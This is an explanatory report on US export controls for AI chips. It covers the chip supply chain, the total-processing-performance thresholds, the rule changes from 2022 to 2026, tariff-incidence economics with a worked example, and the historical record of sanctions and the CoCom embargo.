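# Who bears the costs of AI chip export controls, and do they work?

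## What are AI chip export controls, and what are they for?

AI chip export controls are government rules on who abroad may buy the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States has the most extensive controls. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to sell China the fastest AI chips and many of the machines that make them. China is the main target, but the rules also cover other countries under a US arms embargo and, on paper, once covered most of the world. BIS has changed the rules every year since they began, usually to close a gap but, since 2025, sometimes to allow more chip sales.

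### The supply chain

Most of the computation in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying grids of numbers together. Each multiplication breaks up into many small sums that don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel can do it far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games, are built this way. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the de facto standard for both training models and inference, which means running a trained model to answer its users.

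The same study found that the speed of data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, the leading designer, doubled about every 1.43 years on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. At that rate, a buyer limited to four-year-old chips would have roughly a seventh of the speed per chip of the newest ones, so cutting off new chips looks like a strong measure even if buyers keep their old ones. Memory has improved more slowly, doubling in size and bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Arithmetic units sit idle when numbers do not reach them in time, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor.

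Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips, the memory they use, or the machines needed to make them. Nvidia designs its chips in California but relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

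Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent, according to Stanford AI Index figures reproduced in *Beyond Chips* by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank. Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia by designing their own chips, but all three have TSMC make them. The chipmaking equipment industry is similarly concentrated. *Beyond Chips* lists five big suppliers (ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), and 89 percent of the industry's value added comes from the United States, Europe and Japan.

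A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off, and the controls work by restricting supply at several chokepoints at once. Opinions differ on which one matters most. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tight controls, names three components China must master: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging and the logic chips that do the arithmetic. It argues that Washington has direct leverage mainly over logic chips. That may be right about what Chinese engineers can develop at home, but it understates the current rules, which also restrict sales of foreign HBM to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Chinese chips, and Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington to relax the HBM control.

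### How a control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the President regulate exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. BIS keeps a list of these items with technical descriptions; the entry for AI chips is 3A090. A seller checks whether the product fits an entry, where it is going and who will use it. These facts determine whether the seller must get a licence from BIS before exporting.

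How BIS treats a licence application depends on its review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers describe this standard as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without presuming an answer. A licence is required under both policies, but switching between them can open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled chips.

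A second instrument, the Entity List, restricts sales to named foreign organisations. Sellers need a licence to send them US goods, even if other firms in the same country can buy the same goods without one. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019. Companies can get around the list by restructuring. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a state-backed consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers.

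These controls would achieve little if they applied only to goods shipped from the United States. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor ships from Singapore to Shenzhen never enters the country. US law covers some foreign goods because they contain more than a minimal share of US parts, but the foreign direct product rule is the stronger tool. It covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip in the world. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, then extended it to advanced computing chips in 2022 and to chipmaking equipment in 2024. Countries with similar controls can get exemptions, and the United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands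 to align their equipment rules with its own.

### Total processing performance

For chips, most of the weight falls on one number. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers going in. The 2 follows an industry convention that counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already include that doubling, so in practice one takes the datasheet speed and multiplies it by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, has a TPP of 4,800. If different formats give different results, the highest counts.

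Nvidia rates the server version of its H100, the chip at the centre of the 2022 rules, at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion, multiplied by 8, gives nearly the same result. Nvidia's headline speeds are twice as high because they assume matrices in which half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip, whereas BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices. The H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2,368 either way.

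An independent calculation supports the ratio between the two results. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's B300, its top chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, which has the H100's processor but more memory. The H200 therefore has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which matches 15,832 divided by 2,368.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the thresholds in the October 2023 rules. Under those rules, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence whatever its size. Below that level, BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to prevent firms from avoiding the controls by selling several small chips in place of one large one. The controls cover chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density is at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if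 their density is at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a die of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. Its TPP is therefore 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about a tenth below the 3.2 threshold.

TPP is a crude measure of what a chip can do. It leaves out memory, and the H20 moves data to and from memory somewhat faster than the H100 (about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35). Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate an answer more than arithmetic does, so the H20's inference performance is much more than 15 percent of the H100's. A TPP threshold also doesn't limit how many chips a customer may buy.

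### The rules since 2022

Chip design and rule-writing have chased each other from the start, as the dates show.

- October 2022: BIS required licences for exports to China of chips that both reached 4,800 on the measure it later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so the company brought out the A800 and H800 for China with the data link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment.
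- October 2023: BIS dropped the data-link condition and added the density thresholds, which put the A800 and H800 under control. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to Chinese-owned firms outside China, and Nvidia responded with the H20.
- December 2024: BIS placed controls on HBM and on more types of equipment, widened the foreign direct product rule and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
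- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It set up worldwide licensing in three tiers, with 18 partner countries exempt, China, Russia and North Korea facing a presumption of denial, and most other countries under caps on computing power.
- April 2025: BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China.
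- May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and of the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions that include a cap on volume.
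- May 2026: BIS issued guidance that Chinese-owned firms abroad still needed a licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, trace the need for it to confusion over which parts of the Diffusion Rule remained alive.
- November 2026: A rule in force from the 19th brought in licences for chips bound for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

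The January 2026 change was substantial. It set an upper limit of 21,000 TPP, which is nearly nine times the H20's TPP and just above that of AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900. It also capped memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second, so BIS no longer relies on TPP alone. Exporters still need a licence, however, so whether chips are shipped depends on how BIS decides the applications.

### What the controls are for

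In 2022 and 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security officially justified the controls on military grounds. It wrote that the exports it was restricting would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts", because advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also committed not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with ordinary trade, so cost was part of the official standard from the beginning.

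The controls also had other aims. The Congressional Research Service describes an effort to sustain the American lead in chips and AI, slow China's development of competing capabilities, and hold back its attempt to build a self-sufficient chip industry. These aims are in tension, because a country that cannot buy foreign chips has more reason to make its own. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the controls have sped up China's push for self-sufficiency while making limited progress on their original goals. People who favour selling China more chips share this worry and hope to keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers.

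By January 2026 the emphasis had shifted to staying ahead of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its new review policy by the need to keep American technology superior, and said the conditions on sales would ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States or reduce its supply. This is a looser goal than keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands, because a policy can meet it while allowing China to buy many chips. The November 2026 rule moved back towards denial. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping buyers from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

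Because the controls have such mixed aims, whether they "work" is three separate questions. Much of the public argument comes from people who answer one and think they have answered another.

The controls achieve denial if Chinese developers have less computing power than they would have had without them. Nvidia's lost sales are not enough to show this, because a buyer may replace an H100 it cannot get with a Huawei chip, a smuggled chip or a rented one. A count of the chips that get through is not enough either, because it does not show how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without the controls. The usual measure is the compute gap, the ratio of AI computing power available to American developers to that available to Chinese developers, but this ratio also depends on how much each side spends.

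Delay means that Chinese AI models reach a given level of ability later than they otherwise would. It is measured by the capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on the same tests. Denial can succeed without causing much delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s to train a model that drew worldwide attention, after reworking its software to get around the chips' slower data links. Chinese models may also trail for reasons unrelated to chips, such as less capital, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the controls hold them back. The American Action Forum argues that policymakers should treat the controls as a way to slow China's progress and should not expect them to stop it.

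The hardest question is whether the controls are worth their cost, because no market puts a price on a few months of delay in an adversary's AI, and the value of that delay surely depends on what happens in those months. A short delay at a decisive moment could justify a large cost, while a longer one might not if it left China with a chip industry that no longer needed foreign suppliers. The cost is easier to estimate, but Nvidia's lost revenue is only the most visible part of it. American chip buyers, equipment makers in Japan and the Netherlands, and Chinese AI companies and their customers may each bear some of the cost, and the law that imposes a restriction does not determine how they share it.

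## How can economics tell who pays for a trade restriction?

Incidence is economists' term for how a burden is divided among sellers, buyers and others, and it often differs from what the law prescribes. When the United States puts a tariff on an import, the American importer has to pay it to customs. But if the foreign exporter cuts its price to keep the sale, the exporter in effect pays part of the tariff. Pass-through is the share of the tariff that ends up in the price the buyer pays.

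*Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) illustrates how importers and exporters can share a tariff, using a good that sells for $100 before a 25 percent tariff. If the exporter holds its price, the importer pays $125 and bears the whole tariff. If the exporter cuts its price to $80, the importer still pays $100 and the exporter bears the whole tariff. If the exporter cuts its price to $96, the importer pays $120, so the importer bears $20 of the $24 duty and the exporter bears $4.

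### The less flexible side bears more

When a government puts a small tax on each unit sold in a market with many competing sellers, buyers pay more per unit, sellers keep less, and the two changes add up to the tax. Buyers and sellers then cut back by the same amount, because every unit sold is a unit bought. The side with fewer alternatives needs a larger price change before it cuts back that much, so it bears more of the tax.

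Elasticity measures this readiness: it is the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by one percent. Treating the elasticity of demand as a positive number,

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear three quarters of a tax. A $100 tax raises their price by $75 and lowers what sellers keep by $25. If sellers can produce any amount at the same unit cost, supply is infinitely elastic and buyers bear all of it.

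A ban works like a tax so high that trade stops. Buyers and sellers each lose everything they used to gain from trading, and if the supply and demand curves are straight lines, those losses are split in the same proportion as the burden of a small tax.

The formula is hard to apply to AI chips because it requires a supply curve, which a dominant seller doesn't have. A competitive firm takes the market price as given and sells until making one more unit would cost as much as that price. Nvidia chooses its price, and sets it far above the cost of making one more chip. Part of that margin pays for research and design, which the company has to fund before it sells anything. Nvidia loses its margin on every sale that a tax or ban prevents. But if each extra chip costs the same to make, the formula would treat supply as infinitely elastic and imply that the seller loses nothing.

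Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, set out a version for sellers that choose their own prices:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + Γ + Φ)

Γ (gamma) measures how much the seller cuts its markup as its price rises relative to its rivals' prices. Φ (phi) measures how much the cost of an extra unit falls when the seller produces less. When both are zero, the buyer's price rises by the full tariff, even if the seller has a large markup. When Γ is 1 and Φ is zero, it rises by half the tariff. The buyer's share therefore depends on how customers respond as the price rises, not on market power alone. Economists need data to measure that response.

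### What the tariff studies found

The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 gave economists an unusually good test of who pays, because the Trump administration taxed some products from some countries and left similar goods alone. Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare*, took US customs records for about 16,000 product categories and divided value by quantity to get the price each country's exporters charged before duty. They then compared twelve-month changes in those prices with changes in the tariff, after allowing for price movements common to a product or to a country. A 10 percent tariff was associated with a fall of about 0.1 percent in exporters' prices, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. American importers and their customers paid $15.6 billion in duties in 2018 and lost another $8.2 billion because the tariffs led them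 to buy less or buy elsewhere. Economists call the second sum a deadweight loss, because nobody receives it.

*The Return to Protectionism* (Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) compared the same product from targeted and untargeted countries and also found complete pass-through. Imports of the targeted goods fell by 31.7 percent. American buyers lost $51 billion to higher import costs, but most of that went to the US Treasury as revenue, and American producers gained $9.4 billion because they faced less foreign competition. The country as a whole lost $7.2 billion, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

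Most studies of the much larger 2025 tariffs agree that Americans paid nearly all of the cost, though the estimates are a little below 100 percent:

- The New York Fed study by Amiti and colleagues put the American share at 94 percent for January to August 2025, falling to 86 percent in November as exporters began to give ground.
- Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues, in *America's own goal*, used more than 25 million shipments worth nearly $4 trillion and arrived at 96 percent.
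- Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, estimated 90 percent, with a range of 80 to 100 depending on the time span and the statistical controls.
- Gopinath and Neiman's first estimate was 94 percent, which the published version of Gopinath and Neiman, in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, lowered to 92. For 2018–19 they found 80 percent over a two-year window, so exporters may absorb more as time passes.

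The main dissenting finding matters for chips because it concerns large sellers. In *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, Freund found that foreign exporters absorbed 40 to 50 percent of the 2025 tariff increases. Dominant exporters absorbed 50 to 65 percent, while small suppliers passed on most or all of the tariff. In *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, Durante and York write that the result depends on weighting each product by its trade value before the tariffs, so that a $100 billion category counts for more than a $100 one.

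That weighting makes sense if the question is who paid the total bill, but it probably can't explain the whole disagreement. Gopinath and Neiman also ran a version weighted by trade value and still got about 90 percent for 2025, with a wide margin of error. Durante and York add that importers may have switched to cheaper varieties within a product category, which looks the same in customs data as exporters cutting prices. They also cite work by Ganapati and Hottman that points the other way, because it allows for exporters' unit costs rising as their volumes fall. A firm whose costs rise while its price stays flat has absorbed some of the tariff in its margin. With that correction, pass-through for 2018–19 drops from nearly complete to 60 percent. The 90 percent figures therefore look too high to apply to a dominant exporter with high fixed costs.

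All of these estimates measure prices at the border, and retail prices rise by a much smaller percentage. *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs* (Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, 2025) estimated retail pass-through at 20 percent. This is consistent with the border figures because the import price is only part of the shelf price. If an importer pays $40 for something that a shop sells for $100, a 10 percent tariff adds $4, or 4 percent of the shelf price, even when every firm passes on the full cost of the tariff.

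Firms along the supply chain can also shift the burden. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein found that about 26 percent of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices, and that more than a third of this came indirectly, through costlier parts and higher markups at American producers. Marginal Revolution's *Who Pays for Tariffs Along the Supply Chain?* (2025) summarises a study of wine tariffs by Flaaen, Hortaçsu and co-authors. Importers earned less per bottle while distributors and retailers earned more, and consumers paid more in higher prices than the government collected in tariffs. The wine trade also changed its products to avoid the duty, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under an export-control threshold.

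### From a tariff to an export ban

The distinction between legal duty and economic burden also applies to export controls, as does the principle that the less flexible side loses more, provided that flexibility includes every alternative each side has. A Chinese developer can, for example, use a Huawei chip or rent a data centre abroad. Nvidia's main alternative is to sell the same chip to another customer.

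Pass-through rates from tariffs can't be applied to a complete ban, because they describe the prices of goods that people still trade, and a ban leaves no legal sales to price. Even for tariffs, price is a poor guide to what sellers lose. When other countries retaliated in 2018, American exporters kept their prices up, so by the usual measure foreign buyers bore the entire tariff. But the 2019 paper by Amiti and colleagues estimated that each 1 percent of tariff cut the value of those exports by 3.9 percent, and that the total loss reached about $2.4 billion a month by the end of the year. Indian exporters did much the same when the United States raised tariffs on them in 2025. The Kiel Institute, where Hinz and colleagues did their study, wrote, "They shipped less, not cheaper." Under a complete ban, sellers lose all their legal sales to the banned market.

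A ban also raises no revenue, and revenue is the main reason the 2025 tariffs cost the United States so little overall. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put the tariffs' net effect between a loss of 0.13 percent of GDP and a gain of 0.10 percent, because federal revenue and higher incomes offset most of what consumers lost. An export ban gives the country that imposes it no such offset. The producers it shelters from competition are in the other country, so an American export ban protects a Chinese chip designer much as a Chinese import ban would.

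Licences with a volume limit fall in between. Amiti and colleagues show that in a competitive market an import quota has the same effects as a tariff, provided the government auctions the right to import. If the government gives that right to foreign firms for free, they keep the difference between the good's price and its cost. Similarly, a cap on chip exports raises the price in China, and the licence holders keep the difference unless the government charges for the licences.

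Economists who study tariffs count a loss to buyers as a cost. Export controls are meant to deprive certain buyers of something, so American officials may regard a loss to Chinese developers as the purpose. But the dollar value of that loss is a poor measure of how much computing power the controls deny, because a developer that pays twice as much for the same number of chips loses a lot of money but no computing power.

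The method is the hardest part of the tariff research to apply to chip controls. Economists could measure the effect of tariffs because they had thousands of products to compare, some taxed and some not. The chip controls cover a few products from a few firms, and they began during an AI boom that was raising demand everywhere. This problem may already appear in Gopinath and Neiman's figures for semiconductors and electronic components in 2025. Measured pass-through was 134 percent, meaning that prices before duty rose as well, probably for reasons unrelated to tariffs. Anyone estimating the cost of the chip controls has to assume part of the answer, because there is no unaffected market for advanced AI chips to show what Nvidia would have sold without them.

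### A worked example

Invented numbers make the assumptions easier to see. Suppose one company sells an AI chip in China, where yearly demand is

P = 45,000 − 0.04Q

P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of chips. Nobody buys at $45,000, and customers buy another thousand chips for each $40 the price falls below that. Each chip costs $5,000 to make, and the seller charges every customer in China the same price.

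To sell one more chip, the company has to lower the price on all the others, so the extra revenue from that chip, 45,000 − 0.08Q, is less than its price. The company expands until this extra revenue equals the $5,000 cost, at 500,000 chips and a price of $25,000. It makes $20,000 on each chip, or $10 billion in all, and has to pay for research out of that. Buyers would have paid between $25,000 and $45,000 per chip, or $35,000 on average, so together they are $5 billion better off than without the chips.

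A ban wipes out both sums. The seller loses $10 billion and the buyers lose $5 billion. The competitive formula, with its infinitely elastic supply, would have put the seller's share at zero. (The two-to-one split comes from assuming straight-line demand and a constant unit cost, and is not an estimate for any real company.)

**Scarce capacity.** Now suppose the seller's factories are full and customers elsewhere are waiting to buy at $24,000. After the ban, it sells them the 500,000 chips and earns $1,000 less on each, a loss of $0.5 billion. The Chinese buyers still lose $5 billion. In a shortage, a ban mostly changes who gets the chips, which is the best economic argument that chip controls cost the country imposing them little.

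The argument holds only if the queue is long enough to absorb the extra chips without a price cut. If the company also sells 4 million chips elsewhere and has to cut their price by 1 percent, it loses nearly another $1 billion, which those customers gain. The chips also have to suit other customers. If the company has already made 500,000 chips to a design that only Chinese customers want, it loses the $2.5 billion it spent making them on top of the $10 billion in profit. Once supply catches up with demand, the yearly loss rises back towards $10 billion.

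The $0.5 billion figure also assumes that the seller was charging China $25,000 per chip before the ban. A company that knew it could get $24,000 elsewhere would have made more by selling China 262,500 chips at $34,500. From that starting point, a ban costs it about $2.8 billion. Scarcity still makes the ban much cheaper for the seller, but by less than in the simple comparison.

In the case with spare capacity, a government cap of 250,000 chips, half the original number, raises the price in China to $35,000. The seller loses $2.5 billion, because a higher margin makes up for much of the lost volume. The buyers lose more, $3.75 billion, whereas under a total ban the seller lost twice as much as they did.

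Now suppose the government allows unlimited sales but imposes a levy of 25 percent of the revenue. The seller keeps 75 cents of each dollar, so it sets its price as though a chip cost $6,667 to make instead of $5,000. It sells about 479,000 chips at roughly $25,830 each, about $830 more than before. The treasury collects about $3.1 billion. The seller loses about $3.1 billion, and the buyers lose $0.4 billion.

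| Policy | Price in China | Chips sold to China | Seller loses | Chinese buyers lose | Treasury gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, spare capacity | – | 0 | $10bn | $5bn | 0 |
| Ban, chips resell at $24,000 | – | 0 | $0.5bn | $5bn | 0 |
| Cap of 250,000 chips | $35,000 | 250,000 | $2.5bn | $3.75bn | 0 |
| 25% levy on revenue | about $25,830 | about 479,000 | $3.1bn | $0.4bn | $3.1bn |

The seller pays most of the levy because manufacturing costs are a small part of the price, so a tax on revenue is almost a tax on profit. If chips cost nothing to make, the price that maximised revenue would also maximise the three quarters the seller keeps, and the levy wouldn't change the price at all. A country whose exporters compete can sometimes use an export tax to make foreigners pay more, since competition had been holding the price down. But a dominant seller already charges the most profitable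 price, so a levy mostly moves money from its shareholders to the treasury. The US Constitution prohibits export taxes, as Amiti and colleagues note, so Washington would need another legal form for such a payment.

The same levy can keep many chips out of China during a shortage, even if it barely affects Chinese buyers when chips are plentiful. The seller would keep only $18,750 of a $25,000 sale in China, so it would rather sell to a customer elsewhere for $24,000. It would sell to China only at prices above $32,000.

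The least secure assumption is that demand is a straight line. A different demand curve could pass through the same point but keep the same elasticity (1.25) at every price, instead of becoming more elastic as the price rises. The seller would still charge $25,000, sell 500,000 chips and make $10 billion, so nobody could tell from its sales before any restriction which curve was right. But Γ would be zero, and the levy would raise the price to about $33,300. Buyers would lose about $3.5 billion, more than eight times as much as with the straight line, while the seller's loss would hardly change. A ban would cost the buyers $50 billion instead of $5 billion, because some of them would have paid enormous prices for their first few chips. Real buyers have substitutes that limit what they would pay, so $50 billion is surely too high. Still, the seller's accounts are a fair guide to its own loss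 from a ban but almost no help in estimating the buyers' loss.

### Research spending and protected rivals

The example covers one year and holds the technology fixed, as does most of the tariff research. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's model, for example, leaves out innovation and imperfect competition, which matter most in the market for AI chips. Claims about a ban's long-run effects therefore rest more on theory than on measurement.

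Losing the Chinese market can also reduce research spending. A new chip design costs the same to develop however many copies the company sells, so a larger market makes more designs worth funding. Suppose the seller makes a profit of $10 billion a year in China and $30 billion elsewhere, and a $3.5 billion project would raise its profit in every market by a tenth for one year. The project brings in $4 billion if the company can sell in China, which more than covers its cost. Without China it brings in only $3 billion, so the company drops it, and customers in the United States also miss out on a better chip. But if the company can resell its chips at $24,000, its profit falls only to $39.5 billion, and the project is still worth doing because it brings in $3.95 billion. Scarcity therefore protects research as well as current profit for as long as it lasts. Competition can also weaken the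 link between market size and research, since a company with strong rivals at home may have to fund the next design whatever happens in China.

The other effect is that the ban strengthens the rival it protects. A Chinese designer that spends $2 billion developing a chip has to recover $20,000 on each one if it sells 100,000, but only $5,000 if it sells 400,000. The extra sales come from customers who used to buy American chips, and their orders also pay for software and manufacturing experience that the designer would otherwise have had to finance itself. If its chips become good enough, lifting the ban won't bring all the old customers back, and the designer may start competing with the American seller in other countries. The American seller could then eventually lose more than the $10 billion a year in the example.

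This depends on the rival being able to make the extra chips. Making advanced chips requires equipment and high-bandwidth memory that the United States and its allies also restrict. If those controls hold, a ban on finished chips leaves the rival with more orders than it can fill. It can then charge Chinese AI developers more for the chips it does make.

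## How well have sanctions and earlier technology embargoes worked?

Governments have cut off trade for political reasons for more than a century, and researchers have catalogued over a thousand cases. These are a better guide than tariffs to what an outright ban achieves. Most were attempts at coercion, in which the country imposing the sanctions (the sender) puts economic pressure on the target to make it change a policy. In denial, the sender withholds something the target needs to build a capability and asks for nothing in return.

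The chip controls are mainly meant to deny China advanced computing power. When BIS introduced them in 2022, it did not name any concession by China that would end them. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, calls this kind of measure a strategic embargo, which withholds specific critical goods to prevent or delay improvements in an adversary's military capabilities. Pape classes strategic embargoes as economic warfare rather than sanctions, because the pressure of sanctions is measured by the target's lost national output and that of economic warfare by the effect on its military production. By the same logic, chip controls should be judged by how much computing power China has, whether or not Beijing makes any concessions.

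The two purposes, coercion and denial, can conflict. Beijing reportedly wants Washington to relax its control on high-bandwidth memory. If Washington did so in exchange for a concession, the control would have worked as coercion but would no longer deny China the memory.

### How often coercion works

The best-known estimate is that sanctions work about one time in three. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, which they split into 204 observations because some episodes had several targets, goals or phases. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success, so a success needs at least a 3 on both scales.

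By this method, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 percent, were successes. Modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time. The category closest to the chip controls is impairing a country's military potential, where the sender succeeded in 9 of 29 cases. That rate is a weak guide to the chip controls because the category includes major wars, in which sanctions were only part of the effort. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that sanctions seldom impair the military potential of an important power.

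Pape re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which had 115 cases and 40 successes, and accepted only 5 of the successes, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases. In 18 of the others, Pape judged that force, used directly or indirectly, had decided the outcome. In 8 there was no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 weren't economic sanctions, and 3 were too unclear to classify. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, contested the recoding, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

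Much of this dispute is about how much credit sanctions deserve. Hufbauer and colleagues ask how much sanctions contributed to a campaign that may also have involved troops and diplomats, while Pape asks whether sanctions can succeed alone. Pape's question is the better one for a government that hopes to avoid a war, but neither success rate is much help in judging a strategic embargo, which aims to deny a country goods rather than make it give in. Pape's explanations for why sanctions fail are more useful. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship before they give in to foreigners, which hardly matters when the aim is denial. He also argues that a modern state can limit the damage by finding substitutes, which applies fully to a strategic embargo.

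Newer data give higher success rates. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported that senders had at least partly achieved about half of the goals recorded in the database, and fully achieved about 35 percent. However, the database's success ratings are based on official documents and announcements, mostly by the senders, and a government that wants to drop an old sanction has a reason to say it worked.

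The success rate also depends on whether sanctions still in force are counted. Of the 455 cases that cite human rights as a goal, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure, while 40 percent continue. Sanctions therefore succeeded at least partly in about 40 percent of all cases, but in about two thirds of those that have ended.

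Counting threats raises the success rate again. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets changed their policies in over half of cases in a dataset that includes both threatened and imposed sanctions. This is probably because a target that would give in under sanctions has reason to give in when threatened, so governments mostly impose sanctions on targets that are more determined to resist. Suppose, for illustration, that a government makes 100 threats and 40 targets back down. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those eventually yield. Imposed sanctions then succeed in 25 percent of cases, but threats and sanctions together succeed in 55 percent.

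Threatening a country with an embargo tends to backfire, because the warning gives it time to stock up and look for other suppliers. Threats are more useful against third parties. A foreign chipmaker that expects to lose access to American tools if it supplies China may refuse Chinese orders, which tightens the embargo without any new restriction on China itself.

### CoCom, the Cold War embargo

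The closest precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies used it to restrict sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until 1994. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, describes CoCom as having 17 members but no treaty. Members agreed on common lists of goods, and each government enforced them under its own law. Only the United States also controlled re-exports, meaning resale by the first foreign buyer. The early lists were broad enough to include typewriters. Members later narrowed them to high technology and let each government decide on sales of the least sensitive items.

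The allies disagreed over computer exports. By the 1970s, CoCom's European members wanted to sell their computers to the East, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*. To keep Britain in CoCom, Washington let it export its slower computers but continued to oppose exports of the faster ones, much as BIS now uses a total processing performance threshold for chips. The United States was also stricter than its partners in practice. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States sold the Soviet Union less advanced technology than West Germany, France or Japan did.

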